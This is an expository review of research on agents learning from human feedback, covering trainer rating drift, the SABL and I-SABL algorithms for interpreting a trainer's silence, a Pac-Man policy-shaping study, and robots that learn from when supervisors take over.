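If feedback depends on the agent's policy, it should stay the same when the agent's behaviour does. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) designed the study in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* to compare two types of feedback, but it also tests this. They showed 90 crowdworkers 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them the clips were repeated. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10, known as scalar feedback.

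The average rating shifted by more than about a twentieth of the scale between the two rounds for 74 of the 90 people. The shift was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 who gave binary ratings and 27 of the 45 who gave numbers. On individual clips, people repeated their good-or-bad rating 76% of the time but their exact number only 25% of the time, though 78% of the numbers were within two points of the first rating.

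The robot had not improved between the rounds, so these changes came from the trainers. They may have grown more familiar with the task or changed their expectations. Ratings rose for 48 trainers and fell for 26, which does not look like praise fading with repetition. The trainers had to rate every clip to see the next, so we cannot tell from this study whether they would otherwise have stopped giving feedback.

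COACH can tolerate some of this drift. If a trainer becomes more generous by the same amount towards every action in a situation, the extra praise cancels out on average, although in a short session it may reinforce whatever the agent happens to do. Becoming more generous towards only some actions would mislead COACH.

Yu and colleagues propose a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics). It sorts a trainer's numerical ratings into a high group and a low group as they arrive, putting each new rating in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. It then labels each rating positive or negative and gives less weight to those that lie between the groups. TAMER agents trained on the filtered ratings scored 4.22 points more than agents trained on good-or-bad ratings, on a scale from −50 to 14.

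Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found similar inconsistency in real-time scores from 50 people who watched agents play three games. They think trainers reward exploration early and later expect the agent to head for its goal, much as MacGlashan and colleagues would predict. Their plots show similar behaviour receiving very different scores, but not when people gave each score, so noise could also explain the differences.

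Their remedy is to compare only scores given within the same five seconds, because they assume the trainer's standards stay roughly constant for that long. The comparisons train a model that predicts which behaviour the trainer would prefer, and the agent keeps learning from this model after the trainer leaves. It then no longer needs to interpret silence, but it won't learn of any later change in what the trainer wants.

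## How a virtual dog can infer what its trainer's silence means

COACH learns nothing from a trainer's silence, but MacGlashan had earlier worked on algorithms that learn from it. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes two. One is for a trainer whose habits the designer already knows, and the other works out the trainer's habits during training.

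They tried both on a cartoon dog guarding a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat comes in from one of 12 points, three along each edge of the screen, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. If it runs towards the edge the rat is coming from, the rat flees. The trainer can press one key to reward the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing. The program has no information about where the 12 points are, so it must learn the right direction for each one separately. The dog's choice doesn't affect where the next rat appears, which makes the task easier than pushing a cup across a table, where each push determines the cup's next square.

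### Four training strategies

Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions into four strategies, based on whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones. The table totals the sessions from two studies with volunteers and eight on Mechanical Turk.

| Strategy | Responds to most correct actions | Responds to most incorrect actions | What silence suggests | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
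|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | yes | yes | little | 93 | 613 |
| Reward-focused | yes | no | a mistake | 125 | 91 |
| Punishment-focused | no | yes | a correct action | 6 | 7 |
| Inactive | no | no | little | 3 | 17 |

The assumption that "no feedback is good feedback" fits punishment-focused trainers, who account for 13 of the 955 sessions. The opposite assumption, that silence means the dog did something wrong, would have been right more than half the time among the volunteers.

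The volunteers were an unusual group, though. Loftin and colleagues recruited some from a computer science department and others from dog-training communities, including a Facebook group devoted to positive reinforcement. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers had a reason to respond to everything, because they earned a bonus of 25 or 75 cents if the dog got at least 90% of the rats right. Replacing the dog with a robot did not significantly change people's strategies. When the dog cried out when punished, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but that difference could also be due to chance.

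The cutoff at one half loses some useful information. A trainer who is silent after 40% of correct actions and 10% of incorrect ones counts as balanced, but is four times as likely to be silent after a correct action as after an incorrect one. People also differ in the feedback they give when they do respond. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot's moves in a card game, and the participants gave different amounts of partial credit for the same failures.

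### An error rate and two silence rates

In Loftin and colleagues' model, the trainer first judges whether each action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε, the error rate. If the action looked correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives praise. If it looked incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it.

A correct action can therefore meet with silence in two ways. The trainer may recognise it and not bother to praise it, or mistake it for an error and not bother to punish it. The same goes for an incorrect action, so:

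P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

A reward-focused trainer might have an error rate of 0.05 and stay silent after 10% of the actions that look correct and 90% of those that look wrong. The probability of silence is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds that the action was correct by the ratio of 0.14 to 0.86. If the odds were even before, one silence lowers the probability that the action was correct to 14%.

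For a punishment-focused trainer the two silence rates are reversed, so an action met with silence is 86% likely to be correct. Both rates are 0.1 for a balanced trainer and 0.9 for an inactive one. In either case silence gives the dog no information, and the probability stays at 50%.

A key press is stronger evidence than silence. With an error rate of 0.05, praise multiplies the odds by 19 and punishment divides them by 19, whatever the trainer's strategy. In these examples, one silence changes the odds by a factor of about 6 at most.

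The real error rates were similar. Trainers pressed the wrong key about 8.5% of the time in the volunteer studies and 3.4% of the time in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. One participant described getting mixed up at first and hitting the wrong buttons. These figures cover only key presses, because Loftin and colleagues could not tell when a silent trainer had misjudged the dog.

### SABL, step by step

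The first algorithm is Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, or SABL. The designer has to supply the error rate and the two silence rates. For each of the 12 rats, the algorithm then keeps a probability that each direction is the right one, starting at 25% for all four. Whenever a rat appears:

1. The dog runs in the direction with the highest probability for that rat.
2. The program records praise, punishment or silence. If the trainer pressed several keys, only the last one counts, so people can correct a slip.
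3. For each of the four directions, the program works out how likely that response would have been if that direction were the right one, and multiplies the direction's probability by the result.
4. It rescales the four probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a rat comes from the top, the dog runs left, and the trainer does nothing. If the designer described the trainer as reward-focused, with the rates above, the probability for "left" falls from 25% to 5% and each of the other directions rises to 32%. The next time this rat appears, the dog will try something else. If the designer described the trainer as punishment-focused, "left" rises to 67% and the dog will run left again. With a balanced trainer, the probabilities stay the same.

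### Inferring the strategy

A designer rarely knows in advance what kind of trainer an agent will have, so the second algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), estimates the silence rates during training.

Once clear praise has shown the right direction for a few of the rats, the algorithm can compare how the trainer responded to right and wrong attempts at those rats. If the trainer praised most of the right attempts and gave no feedback on most of the wrong ones, the trainer is probably reward-focused. The algorithm then treats silence as evidence that an attempt at any of the other rats was wrong.

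The difficulty is that the algorithm needs the right answers to estimate the strategy, and the strategy to interpret the silences that would help it find the right answers. I-SABL handles this with expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two unknowns. It begins with a random guess at the whole policy. It weighs every possible pair of silence rates by how well that pair would explain the session if the guess were right, and uses the weighted rates to choose a better policy. Then it repeats the process until the policy stops changing. The policy it settles on picks, for each rat, the direction with the highest score:

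score = α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

The weight α depends on the error rate, and β depends on the estimated strategy. With the rates used above, if the algorithm were certain that the trainer was punishment-focused, each praise would add 2.94 to the score and each silence would add 1.82, about three-fifths as much. If it were certain that the trainer was reward-focused, each silence would subtract 1.82.

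I-SABL can infer what silence means because the same rats keep coming back and the trainer sometimes presses a key. Without such repetition, the problem may have no solution. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines a similar problem with chatbots, whose users occasionally click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If 1,000 answers receive 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, it could be that 40% of the answers were good and all users respond 5% of the time. It could also be that 80% were good, and satisfied users respond 2.5% of the time while dissatisfied ones respond 15% of the time. Both explanations fit the clicks equally well. In the paper's simulations, methods with no outside knowledge of the response rates missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. Rough knowledge of the rates cut the error to between 4 and 13 points.

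### Trials with people

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two numeric learners. Both score praise as +1 and punishment as −1, keep an average for each direction and each rat, and choose the direction with the highest average. One ignores silence, as TAMER does, while the other counts it as zero, as Cobot did.

SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignores silence and 19% for the one that counts silence as zero. The SABL dogs also needed fewer actions to learn it.

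This is good evidence for SABL but not for learning from silence, because Loftin and colleagues set SABL to assume a balanced trainer in this study. It ignored silences, as the TAMER-like learner did, so its advantage must have come from how it handled key presses. One difference is that the numeric learners add up all the presses a trainer makes after an action. If a trainer excitedly presses reward five times after a move in the wrong direction, it takes five single punishments to bring the average back to zero. SABL counts only the last press, so one punishment cancels the reward.

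Counting silence as zero did no visible harm compared with ignoring it. In the rat game, a direction that has earned praise keeps an average score above zero however long the trainer stays silent, while untried directions score zero. Another direction could overtake it only through a mistaken reward, as in the roll-call example.

Giving silence a positive score would not fully fix a learner that averages its feedback scores, even with a punishment-focused trainer. Suppose praise counts as 1 and silence as 0.5. If a direction earns praise the first time, its average starts at 1, and each approving silence then lowers it towards 0.5. Under SABL, each of those silences would raise the estimated probability that the direction is right.

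The second volunteer study does test learning from silence. It compared I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, and SABL did so in 23%. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three-quarters of the rats right. I-SABL did better only after that, perhaps because it had to learn some answers before it could recognise the trainer's strategy.

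In most cases, I-SABL probably learned from silence that the dog had made a mistake. This study drew more heavily on dog trainers, and in 62 of its 83 sessions the trainer started out reward-focused. An agent that treated silence as approval would have misread most of these people.

Both studies lost many of their participants. In the first, 71 of the 126 people finished training at least one dog, and in the second, 26 of 43 did.

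### What a wrong assumption costs

Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers, whose strategy they could control exactly. The agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to work out which of 192 tasks its trainer was teaching. Each task combined one of 48 goals with a rule about which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the task.

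| Simulated trainer | SABL with the right strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming a balanced trainer | SABL assuming the wrong one-sided strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 44 | 47 | 66 or 67 |
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time with one-sided trainers, but the agent still learned. When the agent assumed the opposite of its trainer's actual style, it usually didn't learn at all. For example, an agent that expects punishment for mistakes but has a trainer who only gives rewards will treat the silence after each mistake as confirmation that it acted correctly.

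With a punishment-focused trainer and the correct assumption that no feedback is good feedback, SABL needed only 11 key presses on average, the best result for that assumption in these experiments. As the agent learns the task, it makes fewer mistakes, so the trainer has less to punish, and SABL treats each silence as further evidence that the agent is acting correctly. But the simulated trainer was never distracted or bored, and it generated its feedback from the same model that SABL used to interpret it.

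### Trainers who change their habits

SABL and I-SABL both assume the trainer's silence rates stay the same for the whole session. Habituation changes those rates, and so does satisfaction if it leads the trainer to stop praising what the dog already does well.

To see whether trainers changed strategy mid-session, Loftin and colleagues cut each session of the first volunteer study in half and classified the halves separately. In 85% of sessions, the strategy was the same in both halves. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that started reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers began punishing lapses to protect what the dog had learned.

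Some participants described changing how they gave feedback. One began by rewarding every correct response and ignoring incorrect ones. As the dog improved, the participant wrote, "I implemented random reward for correct responses and continued to ignore incorrect responses." This trainer's silence was at first a strong sign of a mistake, but it became a much weaker one once many correct responses also went unrewarded. Another participant let early mistakes go because the dog was new to the task, and then "applied punishments to correct mistakes since the dog had 'learned'" the right action. If this trainer also began to praise less, silence would have gone from meaning "wrong" to meaning "right" within a single session. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for such changes.

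Suppose SABL assumes a reward-focused trainer, with the rates used above, and the trainer praises the dog five times for running up at a certain rat. The trainer then considers the matter settled and says nothing more. Each praise added 2.94 to the score for "up" and each silence subtracts 1.82, so the dog abandons the correct direction after the ninth silence, even if the trainer has never rewarded another direction.

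I-SABL is partly protected because it keeps revising its estimates of how often the trainer stays silent. Suppose a trainer praises 45 of 50 correct actions and punishes 5 of 50 incorrect ones. The estimated rate of silence after a correct action is about 10%. If the trainer then gives no feedback on another 100 correct actions, and the algorithm still identifies the right policy, the estimate rises to 70%. For an action that was initially as likely to be correct as incorrect, silence would now lower the probability that it was correct to 44%, instead of 10%. That is much less harmful, but silence still counts against the action because I-SABL fits a single pair of silence rates to the whole session.

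Only three of the 227 volunteer sessions turned inactive halfway through, but this doesn't show that habituation is rare. Participants ended a session by pressing a button when they thought the dog had learned enough or would learn no more, so a satisfied trainer could leave instead of falling silent. Loftin and colleagues also excluded sessions that participants abandoned without pressing the button.

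### A longer task and much more silence

The same research group got different results when it gave people a longer task. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" in a simulated house. The dog moved one step at a time, and the workers could reward or punish it at any point. The workers succeeded in 90% of the tasks.

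Of the 307 training sessions in the breakdown by command, 249 were inactive, 42 punishment-focused, 11 reward-focused and 5 balanced. (A second breakdown, by the dog's speed, adds up to 352 sessions in similar proportions.) For the easiest command, "move to the yellow room", nearly a third of the sessions were punishment-focused. Punishment-focused training was rare in the rat game, but these results show that it is not rare in every task. Peng and colleagues think the dog's frequent correct steps led people to ignore good behaviour.

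Workers also gave less feedback as time went on in 70% of the 54 tasks on which they trained the dog more than once. Of their changes in strategy, 71% were from reward-focused or punishment-focused training to inactivity. In nine out of ten of the changes from punishment-focused training to inactivity, the dog had already learned the command. Peng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from teaching the dog to testing it. They had also expected people to get tired of pressing keys, and the 71% figure fits that explanation just as well.

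"Inactive" may be too strong a word for some of these workers. A dog crossing three rooms takes many steps, and few people would comment on most of them, even if they were following closely. A later variant of the model, A-SABL, could allow for this. In the 2019 paper *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, the chance of praise or punishment depends on the action's advantage over the alternatives, and the remaining probability is assigned to silence. An attentive trainer can therefore say nothing about a step that hardly matters.

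The grid simulations left out inactive trainers because they were uncommon in the rat game, but in the house they made up four-fifths of all trainers. An agent that considers only balanced, reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers will infer that a trainer who goes quiet after a series of correct actions is punishment-focused. It will then take every further silence as approval, even after a mistake.

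### When the trainer may not be watching

In SABL's model, the trainer always sees and judges the action before deciding whether to respond, so the model does not represent a trainer who has left the room. The calculations below use Loftin and colleagues' formulas but do not appear in their papers.

Suppose the agent assumes a punishment-focused trainer, with the same rates as before, but nobody is there. It tries a wrong action that it gives a 1% chance of being correct. Each silence multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 6.1, so the probability rises to 6% after the first silence, 28% after the second, and 70% after the third.

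SABL would not normally try such an unlikely action, because it always takes the one it thinks most likely to be right. Silence is more likely to mislead it on its first guesses. If the trainer is away when a new kind of rat appears, the dog picks one of four directions at random, and three silences raise its estimate that this direction is right from 25% to 99%. Ten unwatched silences, like those the kitchen robot received while filling the drawer, would take seven punishments to undo.

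To allow for absence, the model needs one more number, the probability w that the trainer is watching. A trainer who isn't watching is certain to be silent, whatever the agent does. With a punishment-focused trainer the two probabilities become:

P(silence | correct) = 0.86w + (1 − w)

P(silence | incorrect) = 0.14w + (1 − w)

As w falls, both move towards 1, and silence stops distinguishing right from wrong.

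| Trainer is watching | One silence multiplies the odds by | A 50% chance becomes | A 1% chance becomes, after three silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 6.1 | 86% | 70% |
| nine-tenths of the time | 3.9 | 79% | 37% |
| half the time | 1.6 | 62% | 4% |
| a tenth of the time | 1.08 | 52% | 1.3% |

The last column changes a lot even when the trainer is fairly attentive. Key presses keep their full weight throughout, because a person who presses a key in response to an action must have been watching.

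The table still overstates the evidence from silence, because it treats each step as a separate chance that the trainer is looking. In practice, a telephone call that keeps the trainer away for one of the three steps probably covers the other two. If there is an even chance that the trainer was away the whole time, three silences multiply the odds by 1.6, no more than one silence did. Ten silences multiply them by only 1.2, because a watching trainer would probably have pressed something in ten steps, if only a stray "good". A very long silence therefore mostly suggests that the trainer is away. On these assumptions, no run of silences can multiply the odds by more than about 1.7.

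The agent still needs a source for its value of w. The experimenters gave this information to the cup-pushing robot described earlier. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) points out that earlier methods treat a missing response the same way whether the teacher is absent or is watching and holding back. The paper's own robot, which sorts cups by colour, asks for attention when it reaches a situation where no action has yet received more praise than blame. It then waits a minimum interval before asking again.

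In simulation, this robot learned faster than a version that called on the teacher at regular intervals, and it needed attention for about 19 actions rather than 185. Twelve people then supervised a real robot while copying out a list of words. They copied 77.5% more when the robot chose when to ask for their attention than when they decided for themselves when to check on it. This method relies on people looking up when asked. If they do, asking raises w to nearly 1 for the next action, though this robot learns only from the response and infers nothing from silence.

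In *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), simulated trainers are silent either because they randomly miss an action or because they have left for good at a fixed point. The agent does not distinguish between the two. It learns one set of predictions from the trainer's feedback and another from a programmed reward, and over time it relies less on the first and more on the second. It can therefore continue after the trainer leaves, provided that someone has been able to program a suitable reward.

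## A Pac-Man experiment on reading silence as approval

When Loftin and colleagues' volunteers trained a virtual dog, their silence usually meant that the dog had made a mistake. In 2015 Cederborg and colleagues reported a Pac-Man experiment that seems to support the opposite reading. They gave a learner the same human feedback several times, changing only how it interpreted silence, and it did best when it counted silence as approval. They also found that telling people in advance how the agent would interpret their silence made the feedback worse.

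### Judging the same games twice

Pac-Man moves around a small maze, eating food pellets and avoiding a ghost. He gains 10 points for each pellet and loses 1 for each step. Eating all the pellets earns 500 points, and running into the ghost loses 500. The experimenters recorded themselves winning some games and losing others, then turned the recordings into five-minute videos.

Twenty-six volunteers from the campus judged the moves in these videos, pressing one key for "correct" and another for "bad". Pac-Man stood still for a while after each move to give them time to respond, but they were still silent 30% of the time on average. Cobot's users gave much less feedback, ignoring 95% of its actions.

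The volunteers first practised on one video, then judged videos of two different boards without any guidance about silence. The experimenters then told them that the study was really about silence, and gave new instructions to two groups of 13, which they had matched for playing skill and feedback habits:

- They told one group, as mentioned earlier, to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, because it would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These people were to press "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action.
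- They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. These people were to press "correct" when it acted reasonably well, and "bad" only when they were sure it had made a serious mistake.

Both groups then judged the same two videos again, flipped left to right. The games looked new, but every move had an exact counterpart in the first round, so any change in the feedback had to come from the people.

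### How policy shaping uses a judgment

The learner used policy shaping, a method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced in 2013. It learns from the game's own rewards by Q-learning, and uses the trainer's judgments to tilt its choice of moves. For each move in each situation, it subtracts the number of "bad" judgments from the number of "correct" ones. The difference, Δ, gives the probability that the move is good:

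P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

C is the probability that any single judgment is right. Cederborg and colleagues set it to 0.7, which assumes that people are wrong three times in ten. A move that nobody has judged has a Δ of zero and a 50% probability of being good. One "correct" judgment raises this to 70% and three raise it to about 93%, while one "bad" judgment lowers it to 30%.

This is Bayes' rule again, with each "correct" multiplying the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The calculation treats the judgments as independent, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it the same way next time.

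The agent multiplies this probability by the probability Q-learning alone would give the move, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If Q-learning rates all four directions equally, one "correct" for left raises the chance of going left from 25% to 32%, while one "bad" instead lowers it to 17%.

The original form of policy shaping ignores silence, which is a problem when the teacher is often silent. Griffith and colleagues tested a simulated teacher that was always right but judged only one move in ten. Over 300 games of Pac-Man or Frogger, the agent did about as well as it would have with no teacher. Designers therefore have good reason to try to learn from the teacher's silence on the other nine moves.

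Counting silence as approval adds 1 to Δ each time, so a silence counts as much as explicit praise. After ten silences, the estimated probability that the move is good is 99.98%. If the kitchen robot learned this way and put ten cups in the drawer while no one was watching, the trainer would have to press "bad" ten times to cancel the effect.

A designer could give silence a separate, lower reliability. At 55%, three silences would raise the belief only to 65%, and ten to 88%. Griffith and colleagues, writing about actual key presses, warn that setting C too high can lead to a poor policy when feedback is very infrequent.

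### Telling people that silence means approval

Q-learning eventually masters both boards without help, so Cederborg and colleagues measured how much the feedback sped up learning. The scores below are averages over the first 1,000 games.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People given no guidance on silence | 462 | 413 |
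| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that Pac-Man would take silence as approval reduced the benefit of their feedback by about 40% on the first board and 70% on the second. The opposite instruction made almost no difference. Both groups were watching the videos for the second time, so boredom probably doesn't explain the drop.

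The published error margins are too narrow, because they treat 390 learning runs as separate samples when only 13 people supplied the feedback. But even if all the variation came from differences between people, both drops would be more than twice their standard error, so they are probably real.

Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already mean silence as approval, and that telling them what it should mean makes matters worse. There are at least two more mundane explanations. The scores in the table appear to come from a learner that ignored silence. If so, people who followed the first instruction were expressing much of their approval through silence that had no effect on the learner. Those who followed the second were withholding criticism, which may have been a smaller loss, because praise points the agent to a particular move, while criticism of one move still leaves it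 three others to choose from.

The instructions also changed how strict people were supposed to be. Someone who presses "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better will press it for many moves that would still win. The simulated teacher was also too strict, because it was based on only one winning strategy and criticised departures from it even when they would also have won. The simulated teacher's scores, 444 and 372, are nearly identical to those of the people told that silence meant good. That may be a coincidence, but a cleaner experiment would have changed the meaning of silence without changing the standard for "bad".

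### Letting the learner count silence as approval

In the other half of the study, Cederborg and colleagues used the feedback people had given without guidance and varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as "correct" worked best on both boards.

Reading silence as approval worked best even with feedback from people told that silence meant *bad*. The experimenters had told these people that they could stay silent when Pac-Man was not doing very well. A later survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), describes the study as showing that an agent must adjust its reading of silence to the instructions, but for this group the reading that contradicted the instructions worked better.

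People may have meant silence as approval whatever the experimenters told them, or the benefit may have had little to do with what people meant.

### What the learner gained from approving everything

Cederborg and colleagues ran a control that supports the second possibility. They labeled every recorded move "correct" in one set of feedback and "bad" in another. Neither set contained any human judgment, but the learner did significantly better with the first.

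The reason is that the experimenters were reasonable players. They won some of their games, whereas an agent that moves at random almost always dies, so moves in the videos were better, on average, than other moves. Approving a move raises its probability of being good to 70%, while moves the experimenters never made stay at 50%. The learner ends up imitating the experimenters, which would help it even if the trainers' silences were meaningless.

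Suppose that 80% of the recorded moves were good and that people fell silent at random. An agent that took silence for approval would then be right 80% of the time. But if an agent has just started learning and picks at random among four directions, only one of which is good, the same rule will be wrong three times out of four. The numbers in both examples are invented. Agents in training usually start out closer to the second case, so the rule is most likely to mislead them early on, when they have the most to learn.

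Some of the silences may well have been close to random. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) list several apparent faults in the human feedback, including people looking away from the screen. Cederborg also co-authored that paper.

One could test whether the trainers' silence meant approval by marking the same number of recorded moves as "correct" at random and seeing whether the learner does just as well. If it does, the trainers' choice of when to stay silent did not help the learner.

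The learner could also recover from false approval because it received rewards from the game. With the study's settings, one judgment affects the choice between two moves as much as a difference of about 1.3 points in their estimated values, while a single food pellet is worth 10 points. If a move's estimated value starts at zero and the ghost then catches the learner, the estimate falls by about 25 points, enough to outweigh 19 mistaken approvals. The kitchen robot has no programmed reward, so only its trainer, who is on the telephone, could correct it.

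Finally, the experiment could not have shown the decline in feedback that Cobot's designers saw. Each person judged five videos, or 25 minutes of play, and their feedback did not affect what Pac-Man did next. They could get bored, but they could not stop praising the agent because it had learned what they wanted, or give more feedback after noticing that it had misunderstood a silence. The results are evidence about short gaps in otherwise plentiful feedback. They provide little evidence about a trainer who responds to every move at first and to almost none a month later.

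Cederborg and colleagues were cautious about their result and wanted to repeat the test in other games, including ones where assuming the best about every move would be less likely to work. They also thought that silence might mean an action was acceptable when it came from one person, that it was poor when it came from another, and nothing at all when it came from a third. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm tries to solve this problem.

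### Later work on policy shaping

There seems to have been no direct replication. The same research group went on to other questions, some of which bear on this one.

Sahni and colleagues tested the 2015 explanation for why people had outperformed the simulated teacher, which was that people approve of any strategy that works. They built simulated teachers for a small grid with two equally short routes to the goal, one of them lined with pits. The agent learned more slowly from a teacher that approved of both routes than from one that approved of only one, even when that one was the risky route. The agent's average reward stayed measurably below the best possible until episode 177 with the permissive teacher, compared with episode 109 with the teacher that approved only of the route with pits. Approving of more strategies is therefore not always an advantage, though these teachers judged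 an agent as it learned, while the Pac-Man volunteers judged recordings.

Another teacher knew only the safe route and said nothing when the agent was anywhere else. The agent performed almost exactly as well with this teacher as with one that also gave correct feedback everywhere else. The teacher's silence meant that it had no opinion, and the agent lost nothing by ignoring it. An agent that counted silence as approval would have treated anything it did off the route as correct, including walking into a pit.

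In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) had 24 people train a policy-shaping agent by talking to it in real time. The agent had to find an injured person and carry them to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. People could stop when it was performing as they intended, or whenever they wanted to. These conditions are much closer to those in which trainers fall silent, but the study did not vary how the agent treated silence. It compared policy shaping with an agent that followed spoken directions such as "left". People found the policy-shaping agent more frustrating, and less clear about how it used what they said. Krening and Feigh expect frustrated people to give up on an agent, and an agent that counts silence as approval would wrongly treat their giving up as positive feedback.

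The brain-signal learners mentioned earlier offer some indirect support for the assumption, because they rely on it and have still learned. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, it is unknown whether they would learn better from an actual signal of approval.

### Teaching people to fit the learner

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of the instructions, though it concerns choices rather than silence. People were asked which of two short routes they preferred for a vehicle in a delivery game. Learning from these choices requires an assumption about how people make them. One common assumption is that people prefer the route that has collected more points. Another is that they prefer the route whose decisions come closer to the best possible play.

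The researchers taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose, and let them practise with corrections. There were ten people in each condition, and the training brought their choices significantly closer to the assumption they had been taught. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, had only a few sentences of instruction.

The learner did not always benefit. When people had learned to judge decisions, an algorithm that made the matching assumption was more likely to learn to play nearly perfectly. But the matching algorithm did comparatively poorly when people had learned to count points, even though they had followed the instructions. The Pac-Man result was therefore not a complete oddity, since people can give feedback in the form a learner is designed for without making it more useful.

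Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained people on the delivery game and then asked for their preferences in a new one, where a spaceship had to reach the earth. People trained to count points still did so, but the training in judging decisions no longer had a measurable effect. People who received that training reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game had tired them.

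## Robots that learn from when a supervisor does not take over

The Pac-Man volunteers could object to a move only by pressing a key. Someone supervising a robot arm or a self-driving car can usually take over, correct the problem and hand control back, much as users interrupt a software agent that has made a mistake. Roboticists use the term "learning from interventions" for training a robot on records of these sessions.

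This approach grew out of imitation learning, in which a robot copies recorded demonstrations. The robot's small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. A supervisor who takes over at that point provides an example of what to do. HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, trains only on these examples and discards the stretches in which the robot was in control.

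The discarded stretches, in which the supervisor does not take over, can make up most of the record. In *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), ten people supervised a robot arm and left it alone 60% to 70% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that if the owner of a dishwasher-loading robot chooses not to step in, the robot's actions must have been good enough. This is the "no feedback is good feedback" assumption with a lower standard, since an action counts as good enough unless it was bad enough to be worth a takeover.

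### Learning from the quiet stretches

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, introduced a method that uses the quiet stretches as well as the takeovers. It taught a small car to avoid collisions from about one minute of human driving. The car gives every action in every situation a cost score, and the supervisor's behaviour sets three constraints on the scores:

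- While the supervisor leaves the car alone, its actions must score zero or less, which means "good enough".
- The last 15 steps before a takeover must score above zero, which means "bad".
- While the supervisor is driving, the supervisor's action must score lower than every alternative.

During training, the penalty for each violation equals its size. If the supervisor let an action pass, a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total penalty, while a score of −2 adds nothing. The car therefore never learns from the supervisor's silence to rank one acceptable action above another.

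*Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), the longer version of the paper, tests the value of learning from periods without intervention by teaching a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp corner. HG-DAgger, which learned only from the supervisor's recoveries, needed fewer samples of human driving to stop hitting things (223 against 311), but its car kept weaving. Its final steering was about 60% jerkier than that of the car that also learned from periods without intervention, whose steering was nearly as smooth as a person's. The researchers had trained the one human supervisor to step in as consistently as possible.

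In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. A very passive supervisor almost never took over, so the car got neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn. In a second simulation, the supervisor judged similar-looking situations inconsistently, which limited how well the car could ever drive. The researchers left the question of the supervisor's trust to future work.

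*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same signal as a reward. The robot gets −1 for the last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. Zero was ambiguous when a trainer could also give praise, but here it is the highest possible reward, so not taking over amounts to approval. Reinforcement learning then passes some of the penalty back to the steps that led up to the takeover.

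Luo and colleagues have robots learn from the timing of takeovers because people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something went wrong, but not how to drive. In simulation, robots did much better when the supervisor's timing depended on how good the robot's actions were than when takeovers came at random. A robot hand learning to turn a pen averaged 78 with well-timed takeovers and 35 with random ones, on a scale where 100 is the reference expert. With a human operator, a real arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes.

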